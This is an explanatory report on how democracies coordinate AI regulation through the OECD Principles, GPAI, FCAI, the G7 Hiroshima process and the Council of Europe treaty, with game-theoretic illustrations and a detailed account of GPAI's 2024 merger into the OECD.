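# How Democracies Coordinate on AI Regulation: GPAI, FCAI and Similar Forums

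## The forums and the terms used to compare them

Since 2019, democratic governments have set up several forums to try to bring their rules on artificial intelligence (AI) closer together. In some, officials only talk, off the record. In others, governments agree on principles, test AI models together or invite companies to report on their own safety work. One group of states has also signed a treaty. No body has authority over the others, and a country such as Japan or Canada takes part in nearly all of them.

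### Why governments want aligned rules

A developer that has trained an AI model can sell it in fifty countries for little more than it costs to sell it in one, but differences between those countries' rules can raise the cost. *Strengthening international cooperation on AI*, an October 2021 report by the Washington think tank Brookings and its European partner, explains that where regulators classify risks differently or demand different safeguards, a developer may have to build several versions of a model and collect and store its data in several ways. The extra cost falls hardest on smaller firms. For example, a hypothetical €200,000 in paperwork for one country would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm with sales of €1 million there, but only 0.02% of the revenue of a firm with sales of €1 billion.

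The problem is worse when a product contains several models. The same report gives the example of a tool that combines a language model from Canada, a video-analysis algorithm from Japan and network analysis from France. If rules diverge, each of the three suppliers has to satisfy the regulators of every country where the finished tool is sold, and a small specialist may decide it's not worth the effort.

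Risk gives governments another reason to coordinate. People almost anywhere can use a model over the internet, or download it if the developer publishes it, so a country that lets developers release poorly tested models puts other countries at risk as well as itself. A strict government may also fear that developers will move to a laxer country and take jobs and tax revenue with them.

A company that worries about cost mainly wants the rules to match, even if they are all weak, while a government that worries about danger wants them to be strict as well. An agreement can therefore succeed as trade policy but fail as safety policy if the rules it aligns are weak.

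Few people in this debate want identical laws everywhere. The Brookings report accepts that countries "legitimately differ" in their legal traditions, economies and priorities. It recommends common principles, with room for governments to compete over how best to apply them.

### The vocabulary

*Membership* means who takes part in a forum, and on what terms. Some states adhere to a text without joining the organisation that wrote it. A forum's *mandate* is what its founders have authorised it to do, such as discuss, advise, test or decide. A forum may have a mandate to advise on a policy but not to change it.

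*Binding force* refers to whether a text creates legal duties and whether anyone can check or enforce them. A tenancy agreement is strong on both counts because the tenant legally owes rent and the landlord can sue for it. *Soft law* means written commitments that states or companies accept without a legal duty to keep them. A cleaning rota in a shared flat works the same way, since no court will enforce it but a flatmate who ignores it loses goodwill.

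Diplomats classify talks by track. Track 1 talks are official negotiations between governments. Track 2 talks are between academics and other private citizens. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* (2026) describes track 2 meetings as a place to test ideas before governments have fully worked out their positions. A *track 1.5 dialogue* brings together serving officials and outside experts, who can learn what the other side would accept but have no power to commit their governments.

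National rules can fit together in several ways. *Harmonisation* means that countries adopt the same rule, as the EU did when it required new phones to use one type of charging socket. *Interoperability* leaves the rules different but lets the same compliance work count towards several of them, much as a household can use one folder of payslips for both a tax return and a mortgage application. Under *mutual recognition*, one country accepts tests or certificates issued by another, as when a French driver drives in Germany on a French licence. This requires a good deal of trust, because the German authorities rely on examiners they do not supervise.

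### The forums side by side

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI. Since July 2024 it has also been the joint home of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). EU texts also use "GPAI" to mean general-purpose AI. The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a track 1.5 dialogue that Brookings runs with the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in 2023.

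Government institutes that test AI models meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the testing network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The Council of Europe, which drew up the treaty, is a human-rights organisation older and larger than the European Union. Pax Silica is a US-led coalition focused on the supply of chips, minerals and other inputs to AI.

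| Forum | Start | Members | Decision rule | Output | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 2019 (AI Principles) | OECD countries; other states may adhere to the Principles | Consensus | Principles, policy advice, data on national policies | None |
| GPAI | 2020 | 46 countries and the EU | Consensus | Expert projects and reports | None |
| FCAI | 2019 | Officials of seven governments, with outside experts | Takes no decisions | Dialogues and reports | None |
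| HAIP | 2023 | G7 countries and the EU | Consensus | Code of conduct and reporting framework for developers | None; companies volunteer |
| Testing network | 2024 | Government institutes, from nine countries and the EU at the start | Agreement among the institutes | Joint tests and shared methods | None |
| Council of Europe treaty | 2024 (open for signature) | 20 states and the EU have signed | Each signatory decides whether to ratify | Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding on its parties once in force |
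| AI summits | 2023 | Governments that the host invites | Host sets the agenda; each government decides whether to sign | Declarations | None |
| Pax Silica | 2025 | The United States and supply-chain partners | Each government decides whether to sign | Declaration and supply-chain projects | None |
| UN Global Dialogue | 2026 (first meeting) | All UN member states | Discussion only | Yearly meeting and summary | None |

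Only the Council of Europe's convention can create legal duties, but it had not entered into force by October 2026. It needs five ratifications to do so, including at least three from Council of Europe members, according to eucrim's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026.

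None of the nine forums lets a majority impose a rule on a government that objects. Some have hardly any formal structure. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, find that the summits still run on informal arrangements, in which each host sets the agenda and the secretariat is ad hoc, and they think this limits the effect on policy. But the informality also keeps reluctant governments involved. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) notes that the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration while opposing formal structures for governing AI worldwide.

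"Democracies" is a loose label for the members of these forums. It fits the G7 well, and the 2021 FCAI report gives the defence of democracy and human rights, in contrast with China, as one reason for like-minded countries to work together. But other forums include countries that are not democracies. Saudi Arabia, a monarchy with no elected national parliament, joined GPAI in February 2026, according to the OECD. The UN Global Dialogue applies no political test. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports that representatives of more than 170 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026. The label indicates who started most of these forums and which values the founders professed, but it is a poor guide to who can join.

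### Two illustrative games

Whether the lack of legal force matters depends on what governments will be tempted to do after they agree. Two small games with invented payoffs illustrate this. Each number shows how much a government values an outcome, with Government 1's number first.

In the test-method game, two governments must each choose a method for testing AI models, A or B. Each would like to keep the method it already uses, which is A for Government 1 and B for Government 2. If they choose different methods, developers have to test everything twice and neither government gains anything.

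| | Government 2 chooses A | Government 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1 chooses A** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Government 1 chooses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Suppose they agree on A. Government 2 would have preferred B, but it has no reason to cheat, because switching alone would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. Government 1's payoff would fall from 3 to 0 if it switched alone. Game theorists call such a pair of choices, from which neither side gains by moving alone, a Nash equilibrium. An agreement on B is another. Neither agreement needs an inspector or a court to enforce it.

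The forum is still useful because, without an agreement, the two governments may choose different methods. In the game's third equilibrium, both choose at random. Government 1 picks A with a probability *p* that leaves Government 2 equally well off with either method, so 2*p* = 3(1 − *p*) and *p* = 3/5. By the same reasoning, Government 2 picks B with probability 3/5. Their choices match only 12 times in 25, and each government's expected payoff is 1.2. A government that gives way in the negotiation gets 2, which is still more than it would expect without an agreement.

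International relations scholars call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after a couple who want to holiday together but disagree about whether to go to the mountains or the beach. Guzman and Meyer (2010) give real examples in *International Soft Law*. The Paris memorandum on port inspections is soft law that harmonises how officials in its 27 members check ships for safety and pollution. Once the International Olympic Committee has picked a host city, the losing candidates do not hold a rival Games.

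A self-enforcing agreement need not be fair. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack 2010) draws on Stephen Krasner's account of how power determines which equilibrium states reach. A strong state can decide who takes part, dictate the rules, move first and leave others to follow, or link the issue to threats and promises on other subjects. Each state tries to export its existing standard so that others pay to adapt.

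In the strict-or-lax game, two governments each choose strict or lax safety rules for AI developers. Both benefit if both choose strict rules. But each is tempted to choose lax rules while the other stays strict, because it would attract developers and still get some protection from the other's rules.

| | Government 2 strict | Government 2 lax |
|---|---|---|
| **Government 1 strict** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
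| **Government 1 lax** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Government 2 is strict, Government 1 gets 3 from strict rules and 4 from lax ones. If Government 2 is lax, Government 1 gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from lax ones. Lax rules are better for Government 1 either way, and the same is true for Government 2, so both choose lax rules and get 1, though both would have got 3 if they had been strict. This situation is called a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict fails on its own because it doesn't change any of these numbers.

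Checking for breaches can give states a reason to keep the promise. Let *d* be the chance that someone detects a breach and *F* the penalty that follows. Going lax against a strict partner is now worth 4 − *dF*, which is less than the 3 from staying strict once *dF* exceeds 1. The same threshold makes strictness the better choice against a lax partner. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of all breaches. With no inspection, *d* is zero and a penalty of any size has no effect. Guzman lists the tools states can use to make breaches less attractive: the form of a treaty, compulsory dispute settlement, and monitoring.

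Repetition can sometimes replace a penalty. Suppose that each government stays strict until the other cheats and is lax from then on, and that each values next year at a fraction *δ* of this year. Honesty is then worth 3/(1 − *δ*), and cheating is worth 4 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Honesty is worth more whenever *δ* is above one third, so governments need not be very patient. But each must be able to see what the other is doing. Repetition also works poorly among many states because, as Guzman and Meyer argue, a large group is unlikely to abandon a useful agreement to punish one small offender.

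The pessimistic result depends heavily on the payoff of 4 that a lax government gets when its partner is strict, and part of the disagreement over AI rules is about how large that payoff is. If strict rules win customers' trust and the payoff is only 2, strict rules on both sides become an equilibrium, and each government needs little more than reassurance that the other will also be strict.

Real negotiations are hard to classify as one game or the other. James Fearon, whose argument Shaffer and Pollack adopt, holds that states nearly always face both problems, first bargaining over the terms and then having to enforce them. When states expect an agreement to last, they have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to hold out for the terms they prefer. In AI, definitions and document formats look mostly like the test-method game, while limits on what developers may release look more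 like the strict-or-lax game.

### When soft law is enough

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures legal force on three scales. *Obligation* is the extent to which a rule legally binds those who accept it. *Precision* is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires. *Delegation* is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court, to interpret and apply the rule. Much of EU law scores high on all three scales and the G7 scores low, while technical standards are precise but carry little obligation. The 1985 Vienna convention on the ozone layer falls in the middle. It is legally binding, but most of its provisions are general exhortations, and no independent body applies them.

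The AI convention is also a framework treaty and probably belongs near the ozone one. For instance, its parties may choose how to cover private companies. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". Guzman and Meyer prefer the definition lawyers usually use, which considers only obligation, so that a vague treaty is still hard law. Their definition is easier to use for sorting forums, but the three scales are better for judging how much difference a binding text is likely to make.

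States use soft law surprisingly often, though Guzman and Meyer remark that General Motors would hardly leave its agreements with major suppliers unenforceable. The law professor Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal, whose work Shaffer and Pollack take as their starting point, explain that hard agreements take more work to make. States turn to soft ones when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, ratification at home is difficult, the subject is politically charged, or the gains will fall unevenly. All of these conditions apply to AI. Soft texts are also open to those who cannot sign treaties, including regulators, companies and the staff of international organisations. In the United States, a treaty in the strict constitutional sense needs two thirds of the Senate, whereas officials who know the subject can often settle a memorandum among themselves.

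Abbott and Snidal argue that hard law is worthwhile where cooperation promises large benefits and cheating is both likely and harmful. The strict-or-lax game meets these conditions. A soft agreement is usually enough for choosing a common test method.

Guzman and Meyer give two reasons why states might choose soft law even where they have an incentive to cheat. First, penalties between states destroy value. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which nobody gains, or suffers retaliation that hurts both sides, whereas damages for a broken contract between firms go to the other firm. A harder agreement therefore deters more breaches but makes each remaining breach more harmful. Second, states are uncertain about the rules themselves. If a soft rule turns out badly, a state can depart from it with little penalty and lead the others to do the same, without a formal renegotiation.

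This last argument is strong for AI, since a test designed for this year's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) may be of little use to regulators in assessing next year's. But a government can also use it as an excuse to drop a rule for its own advantage, because outsiders can't easily tell whether the rule was really obsolete.

Compliance is not the right measure of success either. Kal Raustiala, whom Shaffer and Pollack quote, distinguishes compliance, meaning only that conduct matches the rule, from effectiveness, meaning that the rule changed the conduct. A company that signs a code describing what it already does complies fully, though the code has changed nothing. A demanding code that companies only partly follow may still have changed their conduct a good deal.

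Abbott and Snidal describe three routes by which soft law can harden: a framework treaty gains detail, a small group's agreement gains members, or a non-binding text becomes the basis for a binding one. The ozone convention took the first route quickly, with the precise Montreal Protocol following two years later. Supporters of the AI forums can point to the Council of Europe's convention as a candidate for the first route, GPAI for the second and the OECD's principles for the third.

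Shaffer and Pollack think this account is too optimistic because it assumes that the powerful states, above all the United States and the EU, broadly agree. When they disagree, each promotes the texts and forums that favour its own position, and a new soft-law text may undermine an existing law rather than fill in its details. Their main example is the long transatlantic dispute over genetically modified food. The conditions for such tactics exist in AI too. The forums form what Raustiala and David Victor call a regime complex, a set of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions", so a government that dislikes what one forum is drafting can turn to another. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), governance efforts were still multiplying as the UN prepared to add its own.

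## The OECD principles and the Global Partnership on AI

The OECD AI Principles have no legal force, but legislators have copied the definition of an AI system from the same text almost word for word into an EU law and a treaty. GPAI has had a secretariat at the OECD since 2020 and requires members to accept the Principles before joining. The influence of GPAI's own reports and projects is much harder to trace.

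### How an OECD Recommendation works

The Principles are an OECD Recommendation, which is not legally binding. The OECD's Council, on which every member country has a seat, adopts Recommendations and can also adopt Decisions, which bind all members except those that abstain. The legal note attached to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a political commitment and "an expectation that Adherents will do their best" to carry it out. Adherents are the governments that have accepted the text, whether or not they belong to the OECD.

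In May 2018 the OECD's digital policy committee agreed to set up an expert group on AI principles. More than 50 people from government, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society took part, and the group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee turned the group's paper into draft principles, which ministers adopted on 22 May 2019. The 36 countries then in the OECD and Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania signed up, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). A month later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, welcomed AI principles drawn from the OECD's.

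Other countries can adhere at any time, and the OECD now counts 47 adherents. They agree to promote the principles and follow the accompanying policy advice. The OECD then relies on comparing national policies. Twice a year it invites contact points in national governments to describe their AI policies in a structured survey, including details such as the budget and target group, and it puts the answers in an online database that anyone can search by country or type of policy. The digital policy committee must also report to the Council on how governments are applying the text. Its next report is due within five years of the 2024 revision, and later ones at least every ten years.

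The OECD has no inspectors, and a government that ignores the principles faces no penalty. The OECD's policy database gives governments some view of one another's policies, which repeated cooperation requires. But governments supply the entries themselves, and an entry shows that a policy exists but not whether a regulator enforces it. A government could therefore list many initiatives while being lenient with its developers.

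In its review of the first five years, the OECD (2024) counted 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. The adherents and the EU had reported 850 of them. Forty-one adherents had a national AI strategy, compared with only a few countries in 2017. Italy, Korea, Lithuania and Türkiye drew on the Principles for their strategies, Denmark and Ireland used them in public-sector guidelines, and the cross-sector principles of Israel and the United Kingdom reflect them.

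These examples are better evidence than the totals. Governments had many reasons of their own to write AI strategies after 2017, and a count of initiatives can't show what they would have done without the OECD. The review also drew on a questionnaire to adherents. Most reported that adherence had helped them, mainly as a guide for drafting policy, but some had struggled to turn such general principles into practical measures, and several thought they would also need regulation to deal with the risks. Response rates were low on some questions, with only 17 of the 46 adherents choosing their top opportunities from generative AI and only 7 choosing their top risks.

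### The 2019 principles and the 2024 revision

The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone who builds, deploys or operates AI, and five pieces of advice for governments. The OECD calls all ten the "AI Principles". Ministers revised the text on 3 May 2024, mostly in response to generative AI, which produces text, images or video.

| Principle | What AI developers and operators should do | Main change in 2024 |
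|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Pursue benefits for people and the planet, and reduce inequalities | Environmental sustainability added |
| Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Respect rights such as equality, privacy and freedom; keep humans able to oversee the system | Disinformation and misuse added |
| Transparency and explainability | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and give those it harms enough information to challenge the output | Clearer list of what to disclose |
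| Robustness, security and safety | Make sure systems work properly in normal use and under foreseeable misuse | Means to override, repair or retire a harmful system added |
| Accountability | Answer for how the system works, keep data and decisions traceable, and manage risks | Fuller text on traceability and risk management moved here |

The OECD's advice to governments covers investment in research, access to data and computing power, a suitable policy environment, help for workers, and international cooperation. The 2024 revision made coordination more prominent. The recommendation on policy had called for an "enabling" environment. It now also calls for an "interoperable" one, which governments should cooperate across borders to create.

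The Principles rank low on what Abbott and colleagues call precision. Under the new safety provision, for example, means to override or shut down a system that risks "undue harm" should exist "as appropriate". The OECD leaves each government to decide how much harm is undue, who should test the shutdown mechanism, and whether to test it before release. One country could require a licence for every powerful model while another let developers regulate themselves, and both could plausibly claim to follow the Principles.

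That vagueness probably made it easier for 42 governments to agree in 2019, and it has helped the text age well. The drafters finished more than three years before ChatGPT came out, yet the 2024 revision kept all ten items and changed details. But a government worried about lax rules elsewhere gets very little from the text, because it can't point to a clause that another country has clearly broken. One adherent told the OECD that someone still needed to assess how effective the Principles are against the risks of frontier systems in particular.

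### How one definition entered binding law

A law on AI has to define AI, since the definition determines which companies and public bodies the law covers. The OECD's 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined" objectives. Chatbots did not clearly fit either part of this definition. An essay is not obviously a prediction or a recommendation, although the OECD maintained that it technically counts as one. Developers also do not program all of a chatbot's objectives. It acquires some by imitating human text and some from people's ratings of its answers.

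The OECD therefore revised the definition on 8 November 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act and the Council of Europe its convention. The table compares the four versions. The EU wording comes from the *Article 3* page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act.

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
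| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| How it works | Makes its outputs | Infers from its input how to generate outputs | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | The same, plus "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect on environments | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence", otherwise as OECD 2023 |
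| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2023 |
| Change after release | Not mentioned | Systems also vary in "adaptiveness after deployment" | A system "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | As OECD 2023 |

The OECD and EU texts are identical for 29 words from "for explicit or implicit objectives" onwards, and the convention changes only one of them, "can" to "may". The preamble to the Act gives legal certainty, international convergence and wide acceptance as the reasons for staying close to the OECD wording (European Commission, *Recital 12*). The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) names the OECD text of 8 November 2023 as the convention's source, praises its quality, and adds that shared terms help countries apply different agreements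 consistently in their own law.

Meeting the OECD's definition of an AI system has no consequences for a company, but the EU's AI Act uses nearly the same definition to determine whether a company falls under it. The Act covers a program that has learned from old loans how to score new applicants, but not one that only applies tax bands typed in by an accountant, because the preamble excludes systems that run purely on rules written by people.

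The EU departed from the OECD on autonomy by keeping the phrase "varying levels" from the 2019 definition, which the OECD had just dropped because readers might think it described one system whose autonomy goes up and down over time. The EU also put the phrase inside the definition, whereas the OECD comments on autonomy in a separate sentence. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) therefore treats autonomy as one of the elements of the definition, and the preamble explains it as "some degree of independence" from human involvement. In theory, a system with no independence at all could count as AI for the OECD but not for the EU. Few products are likely to be affected, but regulators who share a definition can still disagree about what it covers. The convention also lets its parties specify the definition further in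 their domestic law.

People who interpret these laws continue to find the OECD text useful. The Commission's guidelines cite the OECD's explanatory memorandum for an overview of the phases of an AI system, and the convention's drafters took note of the same memorandum.

Influence also ran in the other direction. When the OECD announced the new wording, it described the update as a timely chance to align with work under way in the EU and Japan, and expected it to strengthen the OECD's own position in AI governance. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) calls this a feedback loop. The paper reviews more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, along with the academic literature, and traces most official definitions back to the OECD. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, credits the OECD for the definition in its AI risk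 framework. The OECD in turn took much of its scheme from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig.

This is a case of the hardening of soft law that Abbott and Snidal describe, but it was easier than most such cases would be. The OECD's members rewrote the soft text partly to fit the coming hard law, and choosing a definition is close to the test-method game, in which an agreement needs no enforcement. The definition's success is therefore only weak evidence that soft law could get a reluctant government to adopt strict safety duties.

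Copying the OECD's definitions also spreads their mistakes. Sun and colleagues argue that the OECD never clearly distinguished an AI system from the AI model inside it. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment. By 2024, in its memorandum, it used the word for a component of the system, for a representation, and for any function that turns inputs into outputs, and conceded that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". The OECD also said that it was not trying to settle who is liable for what.

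The boundary between an AI model and an AI system doesn't matter much in soft law, but the AI Act gives different duties to providers of models and providers of systems. Suppose a small firm takes another company's language model, adds a filter and a search tool, and retrains the model slightly on medical texts. Sun and colleagues propose defining the model as the trained parameters and the architecture. Under that definition, the retraining changes the model, while the filter and the search tool belong only to the system. Without a boundary of this kind, each company can argue that a duty falls on the other.

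Hard law is also slower to correct. The OECD's digital policy committee approved the new definition on 16 October 2023, and the OECD Council adopted it 23 days later. To make a similar change, the EU would have to amend legislation passed by the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, and the convention's parties would have to amend a treaty. Governments that copy a soft-law text into binding law gain certainty but lose some of the flexibility that made soft law attractive for a fast-moving technology.

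### The origins of GPAI

The Principles set goals for governments without specifying how to meet them. Canada and France had been planning an International Panel on AI since 2018, and in 2019 they announced GPAI, which was meant to close the gap between theory and practice by bringing policymakers together with leading experts. Fourteen countries and the EU launched it on 15 June 2020. The countries were five from Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and Slovenia), three from North America (the United States, Canada and Mexico), and India, Japan, Korea, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand.

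Experts from universities, companies, unions and civil society did most of the work, in four groups. The OECD's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) lists the groups as responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Two research centres, CEIMIA in Montreal and Inria in Paris, supported them, and NICT in Tokyo later became the third. The host countries pay for the centres, and the OECD housed the secretariat.

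Experts also had a strong position within the organisation. Governments took the major decisions in a Council, but the Steering Committee, which drew up work plans and set up the working groups, had five government members and six from outside government, according to Digital Watch's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence*. GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) contains the personal opinions of those involved and not necessarily the views of GPAI, its members or the OECD, according to a notice in the report. The experts could therefore write what they liked, but governments had no particular reason to act on their reports.

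### The hosting crisis and the merger

GPAI's arrangement with the OECD rested on a memorandum between Canada, France and the OECD that was due to end in December 2023. Members spent that year negotiating a replacement but failed to agree on one. In the concept note that later became the basis for the merger, GPAI (2024) gives no reason for the failure. Members then backed a six-month extension, to 30 June 2024, to allow time to find a lasting solution.

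A working group, which began with eighteen members, met five times between January and May 2024. On 7 March it offered the Executive Council two options. GPAI could keep its own structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or form a joint partnership with the OECD under the GPAI name. The Executive Council chose the joint partnership the same day and asked the group to work out the details.

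In the remaining talks, which were about control, members wanted clearer terms for the three centres, and one member asked for more on budget oversight and on the equal status of countries outside the OECD. The Executive Council approved the final version on 26 June. Ministers then had until 28 June, two days before the hosting arrangement ran out, to comment in writing, and silence would count as approval. GPAI and the OECD announced the merger at a summit in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July.

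Cost was one argument for the new partnership. Members had each been paying €54,000 a year towards a separate secretariat that overlapped with the OECD's own AI staff. Now OECD countries contribute through the OECD's core budget, and other members pay €20,000, nearly two thirds less than before.

The merger also enlarged the membership. GPAI had 29 members (28 countries and the EU) on 31 March 2024, according to CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025). The new partnership had 44 countries because every OECD member joined automatically, which brought in sixteen countries that had not applied. Only six of the 44 were outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

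The concept note puts those six on an "equal footing", which it defines as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of the partnership's operation, including its work programme and decisions on new members. GPAI also committed to opening secretariat jobs to their nationals. Their equality is limited, however, because the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and although all members approve its budget, that budget is part of the overall OECD budget, which OECD members adopt. India, for example, can block a GPAI report but does not take part when the OECD decides how much to spend on AI.

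### From proposal to published report

Members meet in two bodies. The main one is the Plenary, made up of officials, which meets at least twice a year and decides on the work programme, budget, new members and publications. The Council, made up of ministers, normally meets once a year to give general direction and endorse the Plenary's work. Between meetings, a Steering Group prepares proposals, perhaps monthly, but can't make decisions. Representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and the technical community take part in all three. They can speak in the Plenary but take no part in its decisions.

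Suppose a group of GPAI experts wants to publish a report on AI tools that advise farmers. A co-chair of the group can raise the idea in the Steering Group. The report has to fit the work programme, so if the programme doesn't already cover farming, the Plenary must agree to add it. The secretariat then drafts an outline with the experts and takes it to the Steering Group, then the Plenary, for comments.

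After receiving both sets of comments, the secretariat writes the full report, again in consultation with the experts. It sends the text to governments three weeks before a Plenary meeting. The Plenary can ask for changes or approve the report and declassify it, which means releasing it to the public. It can also do this in writing between meetings. The report then appears on GPAI's page on the OECD website with both organisations' logos, and ministers may launch it at the next Council.

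The Plenary decides by consensus, so a report goes ahead only if no member objects. If the draft included evidence that a tool subsidised by one government was giving farmers bad advice, that government could hold it up alone. The difficulty grows with membership. If each country independently had a 1% chance of objecting to any given report, the chance of at least one objection would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ for *n* countries, or about 13% for the fourteen founding countries and 37% for today's 46. Real objections are not independent, and drafters will usually soften a passage before anyone objects. But softening may weaken the criticism that would be most useful to other governments.

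Experts who don't want to go through this can instead publish outside the work programme under a separate "affiliated" brand, with its own logo and no money from the partnership's budget. Members get three weeks to comment on the proposal. The resulting work has no official approval, much like GPAI's reports before 2024.

The merger thus gave governments more control over what carries the GPAI name. In return, every published report has the consent of all members, and officials have seen it at least twice before publication. This is an improvement if the old GPAI's problem was that nobody in government read its reports, but if its value lay in experts who could criticise governments freely, the change is a loss that the affiliated brand only partly makes up for.

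### Admission and "shared values"

The OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* lists three conditions for countries that want to join. A country must commit to the "shared values" in the OECD Recommendation by adhering to it. It must show that it actively promotes responsible AI "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad, and it must be able to nominate experts who know enough about AI to be useful. It also has to pay €20,000 a year.

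Applicants write to the secretariat and, if the initial review is favorable, fill in a form. Existing members receive the form unaltered and decide by consensus. The applicant may attend meetings in the meantime. Members are supposed to keep meeting the conditions after they join, but the concept note has no procedure for suspending a member that no longer does.

Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026. Malta, an EU member state, had adhered to the Recommendation by the end of 2023 and was an uncontroversial choice. Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) credits the country with a data protection law, guidelines on generative AI and deepfakes, accreditation of more than 45 AI companies, and a research centre on AI ethics under UNESCO. This is a newspaper's favourable account of its own government's work, but it describes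 a country that is active in AI policy and could no doubt nominate competent experts.

It is harder to say whether an absolute monarchy can share the values in a text that refers to the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. One reading is that the principle concerns conduct with AI, not forms of government. "AI actors" should respect democratic values throughout the life of an AI system, but no clause requires an adherent to hold elections. On this reading, Saudi Arabia promised to have its ministries and companies use AI in certain ways. The G20's 2019 endorsement fits this reading, since the Chinese, Russian and Saudi governments all joined it.

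The reading is defensible, but in practice it's hard to separate a country's AI policy from its wider treatment of human rights. Principle 1.2 covers freedom, privacy and freedom of expression, and a government that punishes peaceful criticism offline is unlikely to protect critics from an AI system that finds them online. The human rights condition also concerns the country's record, not just its promises. If members applied it strictly, they would have to look at how the Saudi state uses AI for surveillance and policing, as well as its guidelines.

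To join GPAI, a country normally had to adhere to the OECD principles, apply and get the consent of every existing member. Adherence alone was not enough. Egypt, Peru, Romania and Ukraine had all adhered by the end of 2023, but none is on GPAI's current list of members. Formal adherence was not always necessary either. India, Senegal and Serbia were missing from the OECD's list of adherents at that date, but GPAI accepted them because they had signed up to the same principles, copied word for word into its terms of reference. Values are therefore part of the test, but outsiders can't tell how large a part, because members decide by consensus and publish no scoring of applicants. Forums for AI policy differ widely on whether to admit only democracies, and GPAI has chosen to expand its membership.

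### GPAI's record and its plans for 2026

GPAI's experts have produced much practical work. In one project, CEIMIA's researchers studied data trusts, institutions that let communities govern how others use their data. They began with a pilot on climate migration in the Lake Chad Basin, where they mapped who held which data. They used what they learned to build a tool that lets organisations check how well they govern their data, as described in CEIMIA's *2023 GPAI Summit project retrospective*. Another project has dealt with social media governance, which the OECD describes as part of GPAI's work since the beginning.

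Sun and colleagues could trace the OECD's definition from document to document because legislators copied the words or cited the source. Their outside review concerns the OECD's definitions, though, and they did not test whether GPAI's reports and pilots changed what anyone did. A pilot may have helped its participants without affecting any government's policy.

People within GPAI saw room for improvement. In GPAI's 2022 annual report, the chair of the expert group called it "critical that our Members and our experts use this report" to build a meaningful partnership. Chairs often write such things, so the remark expresses hope more than it points to a failure. The 2024 concept note is stronger evidence, because in it the members' own secretariat justified the merger by the need to reduce cost, duplication and administrative complexity.

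Ministers judged GPAI more favourably when its Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. According to the co-chairs' summary (GPAI, 2026), they called the merger a success and credited GPAI with building "important bridges between research and AI policy development" and with bringing technical issues to policymakers' attention. They also took the interest of new applicants as a sign of growing influence. But they were assessing their own organisation, and the summary names no law or policy that a GPAI report changed. New applicants show that governments think membership is worth €20,000 a year, whether for GPAI's research or for a place in its discussions.

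At the same meeting, ministers set priorities for GPAI's work. They want the policy database to cover more, with live figures on computing capacity and AI investment. By May 2026 the database included more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. They asked for further analysis of agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), a study of AI in farming and other sectors, and more open-source tools in the OECD's catalogue of ways to test and improve AI systems. GPAI will also help make the G7's company reporting framework easier to use. It is preparing an AI Policy Toolkit for countries outside the partnership and plans to write it with the regions and governments that would use it.

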